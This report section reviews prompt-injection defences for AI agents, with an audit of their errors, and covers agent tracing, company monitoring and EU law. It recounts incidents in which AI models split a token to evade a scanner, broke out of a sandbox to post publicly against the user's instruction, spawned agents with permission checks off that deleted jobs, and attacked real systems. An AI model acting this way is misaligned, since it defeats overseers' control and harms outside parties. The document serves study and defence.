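*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) tracks where each argument of a tool call came from. A classifier trained on earlier runs allows the call, blocks it or marks it as unclear. An unclear call goes through if its sensitive values come from trusted sources and are on a list from past harmless runs. A model judge decides the rest, which were 3.1% of decisions in the main test. The agent itself reports where each value came from. The software checks some of these reports against the text, but a manipulated agent could still report a false source.

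The developers of the four systems report these results, mostly on AgentDojo:

| System | Agent's model | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CausalArmor | Gemini 3 Pro | From 5–9% to 0.1% or less | From 92.8% to 86.6% |
| AttriGuard | Gemini 2.5 Flash | From 16.9% to 0% | From 57.6% to 67.4% |
| AttriGuard | Llama 3.3 70B | From 15.5% to 0% | From 59.8% to 54.3% |
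| AgentWatcher | GPT-4o mini | From 22% to 1% or less | From 73% to 71% |
| Agent-Sentry | Recorded runs | Blocks 94.3% | Allows 95.1% of harmless runs |

The improvement in AttriGuard's first row is nine of 92 tasks, so it isn't good evidence that the defence makes agents more capable. Agent-Sentry's figures can't be compared with the others because they cover only attacks that had already succeeded and don't show what the agent would have done after a block. They also come from a version fitted and tested on the same runs. On runs not used for fitting, the rule-based version blocked 93.2% of attacks and allowed 87.1% of harmless runs. When Sequeira and colleagues fitted the rule-based version only on their own, larger collection of tasks, it allowed 79.1% of harmless runs, and a version using a learned classifier allowed 64.4%.

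An important reason given for this loss is that many AgentDojo users leave the details to an outside source, for instance by asking the agent to pay whatever bill is in a file. In the record of where values came from, such a payment looks much like an attack.

### An audit of influence against authority

In August 2026, Ahad and colleagues tested this problem with 24 cases, six for each of four actions: sending money, sending an email, adding someone to a calendar event and adding someone to a chat workspace. Each case had one version in which the user supplied a necessary value and another in which a legitimate tool supplied the same value. The user's permission, the action and its intended effect were the same in both versions.

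They scored these cases with CausalArmor's measure. Its code was not available, so they reconstructed the measure from the published description. When they checked their version on AgentDojo, the agent completed 51.5% of tasks when there was no attack, and 3.4% of attacks succeeded. Kim and colleagues had reported 56.3% and at most 0.6% with the same agent model. The results below therefore apply to the published formula and may not exactly match those of the original system.

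With both models that Ahad and colleagues used for scoring, the action looked more like an attack in all 24 cases when the tool supplied the value. The average difference between support from the request and support from outside text fell by 1.18 with Llama and 1.01 with Gemma. At the default margin, moving the value changed the decision in 20 cases with Llama and 18 with Gemma, always from no alarm to an alarm.

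Changing the action to one the user had not permitted, such as paying someone other than Alice, also made the score more attack-like on average, but by only 0.53 with Llama and 0.46 with Gemma. Moving a legitimate value therefore had about twice the average effect of removing permission. This was less consistent for Gemma, where the harmless move had the larger effect in only 14 of 24 cases.

Adjusting the threshold didn't solve the problem. A threshold that produced no false alarms caught only 25% of unauthorized actions with Llama and 37.5% with Gemma.

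The audit also covered AgentWatcher. When outside text agreed with the user's request, AgentWatcher flagged 4 of the 24 permitted actions and 21 of the 24 unauthorized ones. When outside text conflicted with the request, it flagged all 48 actions. In a separate test with 200 inputs, it reduced attack success from 16% to 0%, but task completion fell from 60% to 28%.

This loss is much larger than the two points that Wang and colleagues reported, partly because they measured task completion without attacks, whereas the 200 inputs in the audit came from one of AgentDojo's attack sets. The software's response to an alarm probably matters too. The version that Ahad and colleagues tested cancelled the pending tool call and removed earlier tool results, so the agent could lose information it legitimately needed.

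AttriGuard blocked 47.1% of permitted actions and 36.3% of unauthorized ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Its judge blocked 85% of the unauthorized actions it reviewed and 66% of the permitted ones. But AttriGuard automatically allowed 57.5% of unauthorized actions, and only 29.2% of permitted ones, without sending them to the judge, because the second run had produced an identical call.

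### What happens after a block

These percentages describe decisions about single actions, but an agent can try again after an action is blocked. Ahad and colleagues therefore ran AttriGuard on 14 complete tasks, with 420 runs in total. When outside text conflicted with the user's request, the unauthorized outcome occurred in 24.3% of runs without the defence and 2.9% with it. The outcome the user had authorized rose from 54.3% to 67.1% of runs, but this increase could be due to chance. The researchers had predicted that the defence would harm authorized outcomes more when the outside text conflicted with the request than when it agreed, but they found the opposite.

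The agent went on to do what the user wanted in 12 of the 13 cases where AttriGuard blocked an unauthorized action, but in none of the nine cases where it blocked a permitted one. A wrong block may therefore be harder to recover from than the high overall success rate suggests, although nine cases are few.

The researchers also found that, in the version they tested, an intervention could cause a later call to skip the usual check. This affected 18 of 168 sensitive calls. A small code change restored the check, and the researchers disclosed the problem.

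Ordinary task scores can miss this damage. In 13 of the 420 runs, the benchmark counted the task as a success even though the result was not what the user had authorized. A bank testing a defence should therefore check who received the money and how much, as well as whether the agent finished the task.

### Why influence does not show missing permission

Strong influence from outside text is a reason for suspicion, because an injection has to influence the agent to succeed. But the result of a legitimate lookup also has to influence the agent's action. In the harmless benchmark tasks that Ahad and colleagues examined, the user's request had more influence than tool results in 75% of decisions when the user supplied the necessary value, and in 17% when the agent had to look it up.

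An alarm's usefulness depends on how much more often it occurs in attacks than in permitted actions. With Llama at the default margin, the reconstructed measure flagged 75% of unauthorized actions and 62.5% of permitted ones, so an alarm multiplies the odds of an unauthorized action by only 75/62.5 = 1.2. If one input in 10,000 contains an attack, an alarm raises the odds to about 1.2 in 10,000. The detector in the earlier example, with 90% detection and a 1% false-alarm rate, multiplies the odds by 90. The audit's cases were deliberately difficult, so the measure would probably do better on ordinary traffic, except on tasks where users routinely leave details to tools.

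Whether an action is permitted depends on how it relates to the user's request, which log p(a | H) doesn't represent. For example, one tool result might supply Alice's account number and another might change the recipient to Mallory, and each can raise the probability of the resulting transfer by the same amount.

### How the defenders could reply

Kim and colleagues could reply that an alarm in CausalArmor makes a second model clean the tool result and doesn't block anything, so a genuine account number should survive. In the audit's reconstruction, 18 of 26 harmless decisions triggered the defence, which added an average of 2.4 seconds, but Ahad and colleagues did not show that these tasks failed. The reply is fairly strong for CausalArmor, whose published results show a moderate loss of usefulness, but it would not apply to a system that used the same score to refuse payments.

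AgentWatcher's instructions tell the monitor to report an injection even if the agent ignored it and acted correctly, so the audit arguably tested it for something it doesn't try to do. When it flagged all 24 permitted actions in the presence of conflicting text, it may have correctly detected that text. But if the surrounding software responds to a flag by cancelling the call, the user still loses a permitted payment. Detecting an injection and cancelling a call should therefore be separate decisions.

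He and colleagues could cite the audit's complete runs, where AttriGuard prevented most unauthorized outcomes. They also already distinguish outside text that supplies facts from outside text that directs the agent. The audit used 24 constructed cases, with unauthorized actions supplied by the researchers rather than chosen by an agent. The cases show that the confusion can occur but not how often it would occur in a bank.

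Even with these replies, how much an input influences the agent doesn't measure whether that influence was permitted. Sequeira and colleagues independently found the same confusion between influence and permission when their system blocked harmless tasks that relied on outside sources.

### Checking permission directly

A defence can instead restrict which sources may determine each part of an action. For payments, the bank could require that the recipient and amount come from the user and the account number from its own customer records. This rule would allow the legitimate lookup for Alice and block a payment if a planted note had changed the recipient, however much the note influenced the model.

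Roughly, CaMeL plans the task from the user's request before the agent reads outside text and applies rules to the flow of data. It stopped every attack in the comparison by He and colleagues, but with Gemini 2.5 Flash it completed only 38% of tasks and took an average of 165 seconds per task under attack, compared with 11 without a defence. Such strict rules make it difficult for the agent to change its plan after reading something, which many tasks require. A bank could reserve these rules for payments and use cheaper detectors for searches and drafts.

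Rules about sources also depend on the sources being correct. If someone has changed Alice's account number in the bank's own records, the payment will satisfy every rule and still go to the wrong person. Preventing that requires restricting who can edit the records, and perhaps calling Alice before the first payment to a new account.

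## Evidence from deployed agents and the people who oversee them

To explain an agent's past action, an investigator needs a record of what the agent read and did. Companies usually get this from a trace, which the agent's software writes during the run. Companies' published reports on their own monitoring and incidents are the other main evidence from real use.

### What a production trace contains

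OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that gives developers common names for the data their systems record. Its list of fields for generative AI, *Gen AI*, covers most of an agent's history: system instructions, messages, available tools, the arguments and result of each tool call, and retrieved documents. Other fields record the agent's version, the model the software requested and the model that replied.

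The standard is unfinished. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved these fields to a separate repository in June 2026 and that the repository still had no official release on August 21.

A trace can follow the conventions without recording any messages or system instructions. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, in the version that preceded the move, requires only the operation type and the provider's name for every model call. It recommends token counts and makes messages and system instructions optional, partly because they are likely to contain personal data. Software may also shorten or filter them. If the bank leaves these options off, its record of the model calls behind the payment to Alice might show three calls and 4,000 tokens but none of the user's request.

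OpenTelemetry's conventions leave some gaps even with every option on. For a retrieved document, they ask for at least an identifier and a relevance score. If someone edits a retrieved refund policy after the run, the identifier may lead to new text that the agent never saw. The only field specifically for reasoning records the number of reasoning tokens. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* also lets agent records name a data source, but no field links an argument in a tool call to the passage that supplied it.

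Suppose the bank recorded all the text. The trace would then answer some questions about the payment to Alice but not others.

| Question | What the trace provides |
|---|---|
| Which account did the agent pay, and how much? | The arguments of the transfer |
| What did the lookup tool return? | The tool result |
| Which model took the decision? | The model's name, if available |
| Did 5521 come from the lookup or from an old memory? | Every passage containing the number, but not which one the model used |
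| Would the agent have paid 7730 if the lookup had returned it? | Nothing, without re-running the agent |
| Did anyone authorize the payment? | The request and the bank's rules, which someone must compare with the transfer |

A trace is also not enough for replay, because it doesn't contain the bank's database as it stood before the transfer. The bank would have to save that separately.

### How much companies monitor

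Google DeepMind has built a prototype monitor that reviews coding agents' work after they finish and passes suspicious cases to people. Shah and Flynn (2026), in *Securing the future of AI agents*, report that the company has analysed a million coding tasks. Most of the flagged events came from agents misreading instructions or being too eager to reach the user's goal, not from hostile intent. Google DeepMind used this work to build a live monitor for its Gemini Spark agent. The live monitor responds to problems such as accidental data deletion.

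DeepMind's roadmap measures a monitoring system by its coverage (the share of traffic it reads), its recall (the share of misaligned behaviour it catches) and its response time. Shah and Flynn publish no values for these. Coverage is easy to calculate, but recall depends on how many cases the monitor missed, so a company has to estimate it from drills with planted misbehaviour. Coverage and recall also multiply, so a monitor that reads half the traffic and catches 80% of the bad runs it reads will catch 40% of all bad runs, if bad runs are equally common in the half it doesn't read.

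Anthropic has published more detailed figures. The table is based on *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's summary of the company's 186-page report. Some monitors receive only what the model wrote, while others also receive the prompt.

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning, from common agent software | Output only | All |
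| Output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Tool calls with significant effects, from common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

About half of the tokens from agent software reach the monitor that reads both prompt and output. A second stage removes false positives and leaves about 50 runs a week for researchers to read. The summary doesn't give the share of these runs that had real problems, so a false-alarm rate can't be calculated.

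According to ai.rud.is, all the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk occurred in traffic sampled at 0.2%. If each call is sampled independently at that rate, the chance of sampling at least one of 100 harmful calls in a run is only 18%.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, after the fact. The company now also runs a classifier that responds to attempts to escape a test environment by blocking the tool call before it runs, ending the task and alerting a person.

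OpenAI found that judging one action at a time wasn't enough. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a case in which a scanner blocked an internal model from using an access token. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran, so that the scanner never encountered the whole token. OpenAI paused the model and built a monitor that reviews the whole run so far and can pause a session and prompt the user to check it.

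OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. The evidence is encouraging but fairly weak, because OpenAI gives no counts and the replayed runs didn't always repeat the original behaviour. The company also says it has observed no serious circumvention of the safeguards since it restored access, though some may have gone unnoticed. One objection, from the blog thezvi, is that OpenAI doesn't explain why its earlier system caught the behaviour only afterwards, or how the new one will catch kinds of behaviour nobody has anticipated.

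### The cost of watching

Agents increasingly have tools that can do damage. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports that the share of "action" tools, which edit files, run code or make financial transactions, rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. The article doesn't make clear whether this is a share of available tools or of tool calls.

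Srikumar and Nguyen also report that Anthropic reduced the extra computation for one set of safety classifiers, which check model outputs for policy violations, from 23% to about 1%. It did this by running a light check on all traffic and a heavier analysis only on what that check flags. For example, if the light check adds 0.5% and sends 2% of traffic to an analysis that adds 23%, the total is 0.5 + 0.02 × 23, or about 1%. But an attack that gets past the light check never reaches the heavier analysis.

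Storing the records costs money too. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that a bank can't practically keep every model call, reasoning step and tool call, and that it should record less and focus on high-stakes uses. They cite network security, where companies may log one packet in every 1,000. Sampling works well for spotting patterns in traffic, but a customer who disputes a payment needs an explanation of that payment, and a bank that kept one trace in 1,000 would almost certainly not have the right one. The bank could instead keep full traces of all payments and sample traces of other tasks, such as summarizing meetings.

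### Incidents with too little evidence

According to ai.rud.is, an employee at Anthropic gave an agent an open-ended task, and old instructions caused it to start further agents with their permission checks switched off. One of these agents deleted a large number of computing jobs on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Monitoring covered neither the employee's use of AI nor the additional agents, and the company found out only because the jobs had disappeared.

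Anthropic could identify the old instructions as the reason the permission checks were off. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no record to confirm this. None of the attribution methods could help, since they all need the agent's history.

In another case, the inputs are known but nobody has published a test of their effect. OpenAI told its long-running model to post the results of a benchmark only to Slack, the company's internal chat. The benchmark's own instructions said to submit results to a public code repository. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment it was supposed to work in, and then posted to the public repository. OpenAI attributes this to the benchmark's instructions, which is very plausible because the action matches them so closely. Re-running the model without those instructions would test the explanation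 directly. The transcript alone is enough to show that the model had no authority to post there, because the user had expressly limited where it could post.

The incoming text is often the crucial record of an attack from outside. The EchoLeak vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot let an attacker send an email that made the assistant leak a user's sensitive files without the user clicking on anything. A trace without message text might show that the assistant had read an email and opened some files, but not the instruction that connected the two.

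### A hacking exercise on the real internet

The most thorough public reconstruction covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts described fictional targets and said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

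In July 2026, Anthropic explained the first three incidents as mainly operational failures. The models had repeatedly written in their reasoning that the internet was simulated, and the company assumed they believed this. Anthropic later withdrew this explanation in a longer assessment, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

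The later investigation combined several methods:

- **Re-running with edits.** The researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the transcript and made it clearer that the environment was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions didn't change meaningfully. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
- **Showing evidence in isolation.** Other instances of Mythos 5 saw each tool result without the preceding history. They were much more likely to take the results as signs of a real system.
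- **Asking the model.** Its answers were inconsistent. It admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see the answer.
- **Looking inside the model.** Measurements of its internal activity weakly suggested that some of its statements were more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it.

Anthropic concludes that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing the task. The edited re-runs are the best evidence for this, because they show that the model's stated belief in a simulation didn't control its behaviour in the way the reasoning implied. The isolated tool results are less convincing, because the instances shown them also hadn't read the prompt that denied internet access, which might change even an unbiased reader's interpretation.

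The same method produced a different result for Claude Opus 4.7. The model identified its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. The lack of information about authorization therefore seems to have been an important cause of the attacks.

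A third model stopped its attack when it realised that the internet was real, but in most of the re-runs it continued attacking. Someone who read only the original transcript might have wrongly concluded that this realisation reliably stops the model.

Anthropic searched its training data and earlier models for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause. It has not yet examined the fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, as thoroughly as the others. METR is independently investigating all four.

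The incidents were difficult to find. The company first used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts, but this search missed a set that included the fourth incident. The company then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. This wider search found no other cases as serious.

Anthropic also tested whether its current monitors would have caught the three main incidents. Its live blocking monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour. A new monitor, which reads the model's reasoning after the run, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it relied on reasoning that indicated the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed. A company that relies on written reasoning should therefore have a second monitor that assesses the model's actions without seeing that reasoning.

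METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of cases, gives a more optimistic view of monitoring. No agent in these incidents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all of them. But an incident in which an agent erased the evidence would be much less likely to appear in such a catalogue. The Mythos 5 test also shows that a monitor can have the complete transcript and still reach the wrong conclusion.

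Outsiders can rarely check these reconstructions. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, complained in September that Anthropic had not released the logs he had requested. The company has since published the Mythos 5 transcript, so other researchers can at least examine that case.

### The people who read the alarms

A monitor's alarm is useful only if someone responds to it correctly. When Anthropic's automated monitors flagged flawed training environments, human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false positives, and the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. These reviewers were checking training tasks rather than deployed agents, but someone reviewing alarms about an agent's payments could easily make the same mistake. Srikumar and Nguyen point to security analysts, who face thousands of alerts a day and routinely miss important ones. They add that an alarm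 about an agent may require expert judgement, for example on whether the agent rejected a bank customer for a defensible or a discriminatory reason.

With OpenAI's monitor, the user decides whether the agent continues. It helps that the user knows what the task was supposed to involve, but they also want it finished and may be too quick to let the agent continue.

Giving these people explanations along with the alarms may not help them. In the user studies of highlighted text and multi-level explanations, highlights could make people less accurate and practitioners tended to prefer the weaker scores, though neither study involved agents. A more relevant test would give reviewers a mixture of sound and faulty runs, show attributions to half of the reviewers, and count how many faulty payments each group approved. Some of the attributions should be wrong, because a reviewer who trusts every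 explanation may do worse than one who has none.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act places its main duties on "high-risk" uses of AI. These uses include assessing whether a person is creditworthy, so the duties would generally apply to a bank's lending agent. They would probably not apply to an agent that only makes payments, like the one in the example of Alice.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, and companies must normally keep the logs for at least six months. A trace can meet this duty without attribution scores. But the logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system, and a record of only token counts would do little for either.

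Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee the system while it is in use. They must be able to interpret and override its output and stop the system, and they must be made aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Before a loan agent sends a rejection, its overseer needs to see the proposed decision, the records and policy clauses behind it, and any alarm in time to intervene, so an attribution computed a week later doesn't help.

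Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a company uses the output of certain high-risk systems to make a decision that significantly affects them. The company must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. A rejected applicant could reasonably expect to hear that the agent recommended rejection, that an employee approved it, and that the reason was a recorded income of $18,000, below the $25,000 minimum. A list of Shapley values for 40 messages would not be clear to most applicants.

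The Act doesn't prescribe a method for producing such an explanation, so a bank might ask the agent to write one. The bank could check that explanation by changing the recorded income to $30,000 and running the decision again. If the agent still recommends rejection, income alone didn't decide the outcome, and the bank should not tell the applicant that it did.

Under the Act as passed in 2024, these duties were to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, until as late as December 2027 for uses such as lending, so the date by which a bank must comply depends on the final amendment.
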